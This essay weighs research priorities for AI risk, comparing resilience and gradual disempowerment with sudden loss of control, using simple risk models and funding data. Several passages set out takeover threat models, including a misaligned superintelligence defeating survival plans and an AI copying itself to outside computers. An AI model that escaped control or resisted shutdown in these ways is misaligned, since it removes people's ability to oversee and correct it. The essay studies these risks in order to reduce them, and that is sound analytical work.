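Suppose a ministry lets AI decide who receives disability benefits. A two-year trial shows that it makes fewer mistakes than the human assessors, so the ministry adopts it and the assessors gradually leave. Eight years later, campaigners find that it has been wrongly rejecting people with a rare illness. The trial was too short to show what would happen to the assessors' skills. Officials approve the AI's decisions, but each handles 300 a day. The minister can order the AI to stop, but then nobody can process the claims. The ministry should have protected its ability to stop the AI when it adopted it, perhaps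 by keeping a tenth of the claims for human assessors.

The definition of adaptation also creates a difficulty. Adaptation does not restrict the spread of AI, but the spread of AI into positions of power is most of the problem in gradual disempowerment. Keeping AI off company boards counts as adaptation because it changes how people use an existing capability. In practice, though, it is a limit on AI, and companies have the same reasons to resist it as any other limit.

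### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a more general argument for working on resilience. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive and recover if it does. (This is a narrower meaning of resilience, since it concerns only recovery from a global catastrophe.) Extinction requires all three layers to fail:

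chance of extinction = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response fails if prevention has failed, and e is the chance that resilience fails if both have failed. The same formula works for an unrecoverable collapse. If the three chances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the risk is 1%. Halving any one of them halves the risk to 0.5%.

The best layer to improve is therefore whichever is easiest to halve. Equal reductions in percentage points can have different effects on the risk. Cutting c from 0.50 to 0.45 lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, while cutting e from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers it by 0.5. Each layer also gets harder to improve after the easy improvements are made, so a large enough budget should usually be split among all three.

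There are exceptions. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, response can do little to keep the disaster from becoming global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead. A takeover by a misaligned superintelligence could be an exception at the last layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a hostile agent could anticipate people's plans for survival and act against them. If e is close to 1 and nobody can lower it much, prevention deserves most of the effort. Resilience can achieve far more after a collapse without such an enemy.

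### When one harm weakens every layer

Defence in depth is reassuring because three unreliable layers can be quite safe together. Accumulating harms undermine this if they weaken all the layers at once. Public distrust, for example, could make it harder to agree on safety rules, to carry out an emergency plan and to rebuild afterwards. Suppose this erosion multiplies every chance of failure by 1.5:

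| Situation | Prevention fails | Response fails | Resilience fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| After erosion | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 3.4% |
| After erosion, with resilience then improved | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 1.7% |

The risk rises to about 3.4 times its original level (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375). If a research programme then halved the chance of resilience failing, it would be a great success by its own measure, but society would still be in more danger than when the programme started.

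Erosion can also lead people to underestimate the risk. Suppose society is in good condition half the time, when the three layers have chances of failure of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and in bad condition the other half, when the chances are 0.75, 0.30 and 0.15. Researchers who studied each layer separately would find averages of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, multiply them and report a risk of 1%. The true risk is 0.125% in good condition and 3.375% in bad condition, which averages 1.75%. The formula avoids this error if g and e are the chances of failure once the earlier layers have failed, but those are much harder to measure than averages.

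The deadliest accident in aviation history, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite, happened this way. Two aircraft collided on a runway after a terrorist attack closed another airport, and the diverted planes so crowded this one that pilots had to taxi along the runway. The attack removed a precaution that would have prevented the collision, though it did not cause the collision itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. An organisation makes the same mistake if its plan for an AI failure relies on an AI assistant.

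They acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers, and they leave open whether it does more good to reduce specific risks or the conditions behind them. The accumulative account is a reason to work on the conditions. Anything that cut all three chances by a third, such as a more competent government, would lower the risk from 1% to 0.3%, while halving one layer would lower it only to 0.5%. But making a government more competent is hard, and AI could improve the layers as well as erode them.

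### Scoring a country's resilience

Researchers need a way to measure resilience to know whether it is rising or falling. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for countries, called SCAF, which groups indicators under three headings. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use straight after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training cybersecurity workers or requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

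Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological attacks. Some of the results point in opposite directions:

| Subject | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Fifth in the world for capacity in one health security index | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in OECD countries |
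| Cybersecurity | Top tier of an International Telecommunication Union index | Only 15% of government bodies met the required standards in 2024 |

A country can therefore rank high in an index and still have a serious weakness. Gandhi and colleagues did not give Australia an overall score, and they found the data hard to interpret because they had not defined how much resilience would be enough or collected the same data for other countries. They could conclude only that Australia had room to improve, for example in its medical stockpiles and in how well government bodies follow security advice.

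Choosing a single score for resilience would be difficult even with better data. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, found that Australia was resilient in the widest range of scenarios but that no place was resilient in all of them. Isolation and self-sufficiency help in many disasters, but Australia would still need trade and international cooperation. Some features that increase resilience conflict with others, so a single score would hide a choice about which disasters matter most.

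The framework also omits much of what the accumulative account covers. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI but decided that nobody had yet defined it well enough to assess a country's capacity to deal with it. They suggest that later versions could cover overreliance on AI and loss of skill. A SCAF assessment covers one moment, so researchers would have to repeat it with the same indicators to detect erosion. They could also check the indicators against real failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. If organisations that scored well on an indicator recovered no faster than the rest, the indicator probably does not measure resilience.

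*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, with Microsoft as the example. A company adds to vulnerability when customers come to depend on its product, and to coping capacity when it gives them tools to spot a failure and recover from it. This change is useful because a company has more control over its default settings than over the number of hospital beds in a country. But the paper assesses Microsoft from its public documents, which are better evidence of what a company promises than of what its customers can do when an agent fails.

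### Many measures, few tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". It lists dozens of measures, from vaccine stockpiles and offline backups to lessons in how to recognise AI-generated content. Some have a long record outside AI. Plans for responding to a cyberattack, for example, are fairly mature, whereas tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. But there is little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against harms from AI.

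A research programme could start by filling this gap, since many of the measures are cheap to test. Suppose 200 local government offices use AI to handle applications for housing. Researchers could randomly choose 100 of them to practise once a month without it. After a year, they would switch the AI off in all 200 without notice and measure how long each took to resume normal service. If offices that had not practised took 10 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 5 hours, and practice reduced the average to 8, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the trial two years later would show whether the benefit lasted.

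Trials in single offices would miss the effects of one organisation on another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained disrupted because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Bengio and colleagues use the case to argue that weakness in one area can undo resilience in another. Testing this would take citywide exercises in which researchers interrupt several services at once. These cost more than single-office trials, but they would provide some of the missing evidence on how harms spread between domains.

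*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists resilience as a research priority and identifies the difficulty of preparing for unknown incidents as the main challenge. For such incidents, general abilities are more useful than detailed plans. For example, an office that has practised working without AI can cope with losing it, whether the cause is a cyberattack, a bankrupt supplier or a fault that nobody has imagined.

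### Who pays for resilience

The British government has funded some of this research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced grants of up to £200,000 for each of 20 projects, or at most £4 million in total. More than 300 applicants competed for the money. One group of projects focuses on workers and includes research on how automation affects operators' skills. Others examine whether false content could worsen unrest during a security crisis, how organisations can learn from AI incidents, and whether AI agents collude without being designed to.

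Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, roughly 25 times the British total. The foundation has also promised $25 billion over the coming years for AI resilience and medical research combined, but Zaremba does not say how much each will receive. For comparison, Bengio and colleagues report that private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone.

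The foundation chose four initial areas for their combination of large, near-term risks and immediate impact. The institute's Societal Resilience team has its own four, which it sets out in the UK AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*. The two lists differ a good deal:

| Area | Funder | Role if risk accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | OpenAI Foundation | Possible triggering event, and possible obstacle to recovery |
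| Cyberattacks on critical systems | OpenAI Foundation | Possible triggering event, and a growing burden on defenders |
| Safety of AI models | OpenAI Foundation | Mainly protects against decisive risk |
| Effects on young people | OpenAI Foundation | A slow harm to learning and relationships |
| Overreliance on AI in critical services | UK institute | Makes each later failure more damaging |
| Emotional dependence on AI | UK institute | A slow harm that leaves people easier to manipulate |
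| Fraud and crime | UK institute | Wears down trust |
| Financial instability | UK institute | Spreads failures between sectors |

Someone who accepted the accumulative account would keep the work on pandemics and cyberattacks, since a weakened society still needs protection from shocks. The foundation plans to help defenders who have little money, which might include volunteers like those who maintain PHP. But near-term risk and immediate impact are poor criteria for finding slow harms. Accepting the account would mean moving overreliance close to the top of the list and adding the links between domains. The institute's team already plans to study how individual harms could cascade into wider crises.

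Neither list gives priority to people's influence over courts, elections and government, though the foundation has a separate programme on jobs and the economy, and the institute monitors AI in the justice system. A funder who cared most about gradual disempowerment would start with people's influence over these institutions.

Zaremba compares AI resilience to fire brigades, building codes and the rules that made household electricity safe. These show that a society can learn to live with a dangerous technology without banning it. But a house fire is obvious, and the owner wants it put out. Asbestos is a closer match for slow harms, because builders used it widely before anyone realised it was making people ill.

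### What resilience might preserve

A resilient system returns to its previous state after a disruption, which is good only if that state was worth returning to. Gandhi and colleagues describe a tension in research on resilience between coping, which preserves a system, and transformation, which changes it. Suppose AI runs a country's welfare offices, and officials can restore it within minutes of any failure. The system is highly resilient, but if it treats people unfairly and they have no way to appeal, its resilience mainly protects the unfairness. A crisis that forced the government to bring back human officials might have left citizens better off.

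Researchers studying resilience should say what they want to preserve. For example, keeping the benefits system running is a different goal from ensuring that people receive the benefits they are entitled to and can challenge mistakes. An exercise could test either goal. To test the second, researchers could submit a few hundred invented claims containing known errors and count how many the appeals process corrects.

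Resilience might also encourage companies to take more risks. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that if a country is well protected against cyberattacks, a model with some hacking ability may need less attention before release there. This is reasonable up to a point, just as people benefit somewhat from driving faster on roads with crash barriers. But if better defences halve the damage from each attack and companies then release models that lead to twice as many attacks, the total damage stays the same, and the money spent on defences has in effect paid for faster releases. Attackers can also use a model released in a well-protected country against a hospital in another country with much weaker defences.

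Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could raise total risk substantially even if each increase seems acceptable. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, the total increase is 63%. A developer could cite society's resilience to justify each release. Comparing every release with a fixed baseline would make that harder to do.

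Simons and colleagues report the related objection that talk of resilience makes new technology sound inevitable and passes responsibility to the people who have to live with it. A school that must retrain its teachers and redesign its exams because of chatbots is paying to adapt to a problem it did not create. Taxes or liability rules could shift some of that cost to chatbot companies, and would give them a reason to make less work for schools.

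### Being able to do without AI

Most research on resilience starts from shocks, but gradual disempowerment can happen without one. As responses to job losses, Bengio and colleagues mention unemployment insurance, retraining, lifelong learning and monitoring which occupations are at risk. These could prevent a great deal of hardship, but they would do little to restore citizens' leverage over a government that no longer needed them.

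One kind of resilience, the ability to live without AI for a while, does bear directly on power. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues for it because containing a dangerous AI might require people to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure. A government may hesitate to give that order if it would cut off water and close hospitals. If essential services can run for some weeks without AI, the threat to switch it off becomes credible. The paper presents this as more tractable than slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, or solving alignment, which may not happen in time.

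The ability to operate without AI could also slow disempowerment. A trade union with a strike fund can bargain harder because its members can afford to stop work. In the same way, a city that can run its buses and courts without AI can more easily reject terms it dislikes from an AI company. Researchers can test this remedy, unlike most others for gradual disempowerment, by switching the AI off for a day and seeing what still works.

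However, someone must still want to switch the AI off and have the authority to do it. A ruler who likes how AI runs the police will not switch it off, however easy that is. Keeping people trained for work that AI does more cheaply is also expensive, and a company that pays for it may lose business to one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues note that because the benefits of resilience are spread so widely, each organisation tends to spend too little on it. Organisations would probably keep practising without AI only where the law required it.

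### Resilience as the main policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that resilience should be the main defence against AI risk. They expect AI to change society at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, because organisations take time to restructure around it. They also argue that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events and no precise model to work from. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

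The main alternative they reject is nonproliferation, which means limiting how many groups can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open-weight models. As AI gets cheaper to build, enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive, and one leaked model could defeat it. Limiting the number of developers would also leave many applications dependent on the same few models, and so vulnerable to the same flaws. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

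This last point fits the accumulative account well, since shared flaws let failures spread. But more competition may not produce much variety. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies into four groups. They think the first three would help whatever happens with AI: protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press; building technical knowledge in government; and practical measures such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth group promotes competition, open models and a variety of regulators. These policies would help if AI remains a normal technology, but they could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

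A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan defended their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale that no person could match. Attackers could download these tools freely, but defenders benefited more, partly because they had better access to their own systems. The transition was rough, and at one point 15-year-olds brought down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default either.

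The PHP episode partly supports them, because early fixes protected the largest web hosts without limits on who could use AI. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and PHP's maintainers are already under strain. Defenders will keep their advantage only if people pay to repair flaws as well as to find them.

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have done so little about resilience because it requires legislators, agencies, companies and local bodies to work together for years, which the American federal government is bad at. Restricting a few AI companies by executive order is easier, and also more satisfying because it puts the burden on those who create the risk. This explanation is convincing, but it raises a problem for their proposal. Resilience depends on competent government more than other policies do, so if accumulating harms weaken public institutions further,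 it will become harder to build as the need for it grows.

Their case is strongest for misuse, where many groups may eventually have a dangerous capability and good defences work against all of them. It is weaker for gradual disempowerment. They want users and local organisations to control AI wherever possible, which would help keep people involved in decisions. But they also want more competition between AI companies, and competition is one of the pressures that lead firms to replace people. Protecting democracy matters most for this danger, but it is the least specific item on their list of policies.

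Resilience can complement other defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a new research organisation, STABL, and favour a broad range of defences that includes alignment. They call resilience "the most neglected component today". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the normal-technology view holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. If that happened, trained staff and well-protected power grids would still be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government that changed course could not take back models people had already downloaded.

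## How should research effort be divided between gradual and sudden risks?

Research on resilience, early warning and human influence competes for people and money with research on keeping powerful AI systems under control. Kasirzadeh thinks the current balance is wrong. She writes that researchers should keep studying how a superintelligence could fail, but that "equal attention should be given" to how social risks compound into existential threats. This is easy to agree with if she means only that researchers should take both seriously, but she doesn't give enough support for splitting a budget equally between them.

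A sensible split of research effort between gradual and sudden risks depends on the size of each risk, how far research can reduce it, and how much work people have already done on it. Even if a town were as likely to lose everything to a meteorite as to a flood, it should spend nearly its whole budget on flood defences, because it can do almost nothing about meteorites. Once the defences are good, buying a first fire engine may help more than raising them by another metre.

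### A simple model of the split

Research usually has diminishing returns, because people tend to do the most promising projects first. One simple way to represent this is to assume that each doubling of effort removes the same amount of risk. Let r be the size of a risk and t its tractability, meaning the share of that risk that each doubling removes. Then

risk removed = r × t × log₂(effort)

The value of one more unit of effort is then proportional to r × t / effort. If a unit is worth more on one risk than on the other, it helps to move effort across, so the best split is the one at which the next unit is worth the same on both. This gives

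best share for accumulative risk = r₂t₂ / (r₁t₁ + r₂t₂)

where 1 stands for decisive risk and 2 for accumulative risk, including gradual disempowerment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that decisive risk is 10% and accumulative risk is 5%. Suppose also that each doubling of effort on decisive risk removes 2% of it, while each doubling on accumulative risk removes only 1%, since any remedy for slow harms would have to work across many institutions. A doubling then removes 0.20 percentage points of decisive risk or 0.05 points of accumulative risk, so the best split is 80% of effort on decisive risk and 20% on accumulative risk.

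If accumulative risk gets only 5% of the effort, the next unit spent on it is worth 0.05/5, or 0.0100. The next unit spent on decisive risk is worth 0.20/95, or about 0.0021. Extra work on accumulative risk would therefore do almost five times as much good. But that is true only of the next unit, and the advantage shrinks as effort moves across. The table shows how the risks would change if the field moved away from a 95:5 split:

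| New split (decisive : accumulative) | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80:20 | +0.05 points | −0.10 points | −0.05 points |
| 50:50 | +0.19 points | −0.17 points | +0.02 points |

In this example, giving both risks equal attention would be slightly worse than the neglect it was meant to correct. Even small changes in risk can matter. If the catastrophe were extinction, cutting its chance by 0.05 percentage points would save, on average, four million of the eight billion people alive today.

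Other beliefs lead to very different answers. If decisive risk stays at 10%, the best shares are:

| Accumulative risk | Tractability, compared with decisive risk | Best share for accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Half | 5% |
| 5% | Half | 20% |
| 10% | Half | 33% |
| 5% | Double | 50% |
| 10% | Double | 67% |

An equal split is right when r × t is the same for both risks, for instance if accumulative risk is half as large but twice as tractable. This is possible, because many of the experiments on skills and resilience are cheap, and a working remedy for the loss of skills seems easier to imagine than a proof that a superintelligence is safe. But Kasirzadeh would have to argue that r × t is equal, and her paper compares how the two catastrophes would come about, not how well research could prevent them.

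A small change needs much less justification. Someone who starts with 95% of effort on decisive risk and 5% on accumulative risk, and who thinks accumulative risk is half as tractable, should shift some effort towards it if they put its probability above about 1%.

### What the model leaves out

Some research reduces both risks. An interpretability project might count as a full unit of work on decisive risk and half a unit on accumulative risk. At the 80:20 split, it would be worth 1.5 times as much as a project that addressed only one risk. At 95:5, it would be worth about 3.4 times as much as a project on decisive risk alone, but a project on accumulative risk alone would be worth about 4.8 times as much. Shared research is therefore a good way to start correcting severe neglect of accumulative risk, but dedicated projects would still be needed.

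It is also unclear whose effort to count. Kasirzadeh suggests centralised oversight for advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, and a separate network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. Medical researchers, economists and financial regulators already do some of this monitoring from their own budgets. If counting their work raised the share of effort on accumulative risk to 10%, the next unit of effort on it would be worth 2.25 times as much as a unit on decisive risk. That is still a clear advantage, but less than half the earlier figure.

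The formula fails when effort is close to zero, since it assigns infinite value to the first unit of effort. In practice, a study that follows hundreds of hospitals for five years is worth little if the money runs out after one year. A small funder might do better to pay for one such study in full than to give ten teams a tenth of what each needs.

Uncertainty about the size of accumulative risk need not change the best split. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 9% or 1%. The average is still 5%, so the best split for someone who can't find out which is true is still 80:20. Someone who could find out would give accumulative risk 31% of the effort if it were 9% and 5% if it were 1%. In this example, finding out would be worth about 6% of the whole research budget, which is more than the field spends on accumulative risk in the neglected case.

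### What researchers believe and what funders support

Opinions about the relative size of the risks vary widely. In August 2020, 75 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance answered a survey that asked them to suppose AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%. The five included a takeover by a single superintelligence and the first half of Christiano's story, in which people permanently lose some of their influence. The typical respondent therefore thought a slow loss of influence about as likely as the sudden takeover, which had received far more study.

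The respondents were not confident, though. They typically rated their certainty at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and for every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The five scenarios did not include the kind of collapse Kasirzadeh describes, which would have belonged under "other". That category had the highest median, at 20%. The survey is also dated, since it took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

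The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave much higher figures in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He saw about a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out. He saw an additional 50% chance that people keep control at first but gradually hand the economy over to machines, until industries that serve only machines use up or pollute what humans need to live. In reply to a question, he confirmed that the two figures do not overlap, so he saw an 85% chance of extinction by 2050.

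With Critch's estimates, the best share of research effort for the slow route would be 59% if both routes were equally tractable, and 42% if the slow route were half as tractable. Few people share his estimates, which he based partly on his impression that between 1% and 10% of AI developers would accept humanity's replacement by machines. But someone who did share them would be extremely worried about sudden loss of control and still have reason to put a large share of the effort into the slow route.

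Attention seems far more one-sided than these opinions. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs centres on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. He now doubts that this is the right discussion to have. His evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the review of 383 safety papers in which nearly every category described a fault in a single system.

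Spending is harder to measure. AI companies do much of the research themselves and seldom publish what it costs, and funders rarely separate slow risks from sudden ones when they announce grants. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants, for instance, cover both. The 5% in the model is therefore an assumption. Funders could replace it with a real figure fairly easily by labelling each grant with the routes to catastrophe it addresses.

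### What if AI never becomes superintelligent?

The right split also depends on how capable AI becomes. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four main ways humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). If AI did become extremely powerful, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight).

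As with the three layers of defence, humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so their chances of failure multiply. The chance of destruction is 6.25% (0.5⁴) if each safeguard has an even chance of working, about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

Each way of surviving also suggests different research. Cappelen and colleagues think that if a technical plateau is likely, preventing destruction requires very little of us, and safety researchers could turn to less dramatic problems such as misinformation and people's growing dependence on AI. If a ban is the best hope, researchers should prepare to use AI accidents to win support for one.

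The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that this reasoning suits decisive risk much better than accumulative risk. A technical plateau would stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but companies and governments could still put ordinary AI into so many connected systems that society became fragile. In her view, society could therefore face an existential threat even if AI stopped improving.

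Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would warn people in time. Her example is the banking system before the 2008 financial crisis. After decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Because of this, small failures did no visible damage, and regulators saw no reason to tighten the rules until the system was close to a tipping point. Central banks now use stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock, and she wants researchers to develop similar tests of society's vulnerability to AI.

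In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that their model already covers slow catastrophes because its time horizon is so long. If fairly weak AI drove humanity to extinction over several centuries, they would not count that as a technical plateau, because the AI would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity.

This reply keeps the definition consistent, but it makes a technical plateau much less likely, because AI would now have to stop advancing at a level too low to ruin society even slowly. Suppose someone gave each safeguard a 50% chance of working, then decided that half of the plateau scenarios they had counted would fail this stricter test. The chance of a plateau falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4% even if the other three safeguards work as well as before. Those safeguards might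 work less well, since aligning each AI system with its user does little to stop people from gradually losing influence.

Vredenburgh's point matters most to people who expect AI progress to stall. They might conclude that AI safety needs less research overall, but in the model a larger share of that research should go to accumulative risk, because a stall would reduce decisive risk far more. If decisive risk fell from 10% to 1% and accumulative risk from 5% to 3%, the best share for accumulative risk would rise from 20% to 60%.

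The exchange also suggests that slow risks will stay neglected unless someone deliberately corrects the neglect. A dramatic accident would attract money to research on sudden dangers, while a slow harm may produce nothing to report. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, two other critics of the survival stories, suggest that mass job losses could serve as a warning and create support for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good example of unrest over jobs leading to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites failed, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, partly because of an old worry about automation. Cappelen and colleagues add that faster automation would make AI harder to remove.

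Careful regulation could miss a slow risk too. The precautionary principle says, roughly, that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that whether a policy passes this test depends on how many decisions they consider together. A regulator who judges hospitals' AI systems one at a time will approve each one, because each adds a great deal of value and almost no risk, but might refuse if all the systems were considered together. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem. They argue that, in principle, each year's decision should also count how it makes later AI harder to refuse, and that at some point the total risk must pass the permitted level. That is correct, but a regulator could apply it only with a running total of the risk, and nobody keeps one.

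### How soon could a sudden transition come?

The main objection to spending more on slow risks is that they may not have time to develop. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its forecasters all now think that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. Previously, the group's earliest forecast was a 50% chance of its arrival before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

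The main reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so the evidence that progress has accelerated is stronger than the evidence for how much.

Christiano described a slow failure in his 2019 story, but he now takes a fast one very seriously. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, would have said earlier in the year that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche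 that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel, 2026).

Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But they agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that society needs a plan in either case. Narayanan doesn't expect any single laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work suddenly, because jobs and organisations have to adapt first.

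Knowing when AI will become superhuman isn't enough to predict when a catastrophe would happen, let alone what kind. If AI became superhuman in 2027 and stayed under control, gradual disempowerment would become more likely, because AI could replace people in almost every role. Critch's 50% estimate is for this sequence. Short timelines are a much stronger objection to the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, which requires years of damage from ordinary AI before the triggering event.

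### If AI changes everything within a few years

A commenter on Critch's post argued that his slow route was redundant, because any technology advanced enough to hand the economy to machines would also be advanced enough to kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed that if extinction happened within ten years, it would most likely come from a sudden loss of control. But he was also counting processes that become irreversible in the 2030s and end in extinction by 2050.

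In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes between state risks and step risks. People face a state risk for as long as they remain in a certain condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit, while a step risk comes from making a transition. Leaving the condition sooner reduces the total state risk. A state risk of 0.2% a year adds up to about 4.9% over 25 years, but only 1.0% over five. A step risk does not automatically shrink when people take the step faster, and hurrying may increase it.

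Collapse through accumulated harm behaves like a state risk that grows every year. In the earlier example, society's tolerance for shocks fell from 7 to 4 over 30 years, and the total risk of a breakdown was 16.8%. If a sudden transition ended that period after ten years, the risk would be only 1.6%. But faster AI could also do the damage faster. If tolerance fell to 4 in ten years, the risk over those years would be 6.5%. This is lower than 16.8% because fewer shocks arrive in ten years than in 30. But people would have a third of the time to notice and reverse the decline, and society would enter the transition at its weakest.

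Gradual disempowerment is closer to a step risk that takes years to play out. People move from a world that needs their work to one that doesn't, and the danger lies in the terms of that transition. Speeding it up would not improve those terms. Cappelen and colleagues describe points of no return, at which AI is so embedded in people's lives and the economy that resisting its further development is very hard. A government that replaced its tax officials and police with AI in 2028 might lock in an arrangement that lasted for decades, even if superintelligence arrived in 2029.

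A society weakened by slow harms may also handle a sudden crisis worse. Suppose an AI system starts copying itself to outside computers, and officials have an hour to decide whether to shut down several data centres. If they routinely approve whatever their AI adviser recommends, and the public no longer believes official warnings, they are less likely to act in time. Work on slow harms would then also reduce sudden risks. Nobody has measured this effect, so it remains a plausible guess.

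The strongest argument for waiting is that capable AI could do the research later. Another commenter on Critch's post noted that AI could help people agree that they were heading for extinction and find policies to prevent it. If AGI exists for many years while people gradually lose control, there should be plenty of time to use this help, so the usual worry that it would arrive too late applies less. Most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so better understanding might be enough to prevent it.

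That argument works well for extinction, which almost everyone opposes, but less well for a comfortable loss of influence, which many powerful people might welcome. It also assumes that people could recognise good advice and would still have the authority to follow it. If officials could no longer judge an AI's recommendations, asking another AI to check them might not restore their control. But much of the theoretical work on slow risks probably can wait, since an AI that outperformed the best researchers could do in a week what would take a small team years.

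The timing arguments change the split less than their advocates on either side might expect. In the original example, accumulative risk was 5% and deserved 20% of the effort. Suppose a sudden transition would make the research useless half the time, which cuts the risk it can address to 2.5%. Suppose too that slow harms account for two points of the 10% decisive risk, because they leave society less able to respond:

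| Assumption | Best share for accumulative risk |
|---|---|
| Original example | 20% |
| A sudden transition makes the research useless half the time | 11% |
| Slow harms account for two points of decisive risk | 26% |
| Both | 18% |

These numbers are also invented, and someone certain that a takeover was a year away could reasonably devote almost no effort to slow risks. But someone who gives a sudden transition a 50% chance should still devote some effort to them, and in this example more than twice the assumed 5%.

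### Which work should come first?

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord argued that people are nearsighted about distant threats. Someone who spends ten years on a specific danger may find that it was the wrong danger, that the solution does not fit, or that other people would have solved the problem anyway. He thought that specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

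Other work is more valuable early. Ord listed correcting a field's direction, improving people's skills, and bringing in more people and money. He also mentioned research that has to proceed in stages, although he was less sure how many years ahead it needed to start. An hour spent recruiting early might produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended more of this general preparation over the following decade and more direct research on particular risks afterwards.

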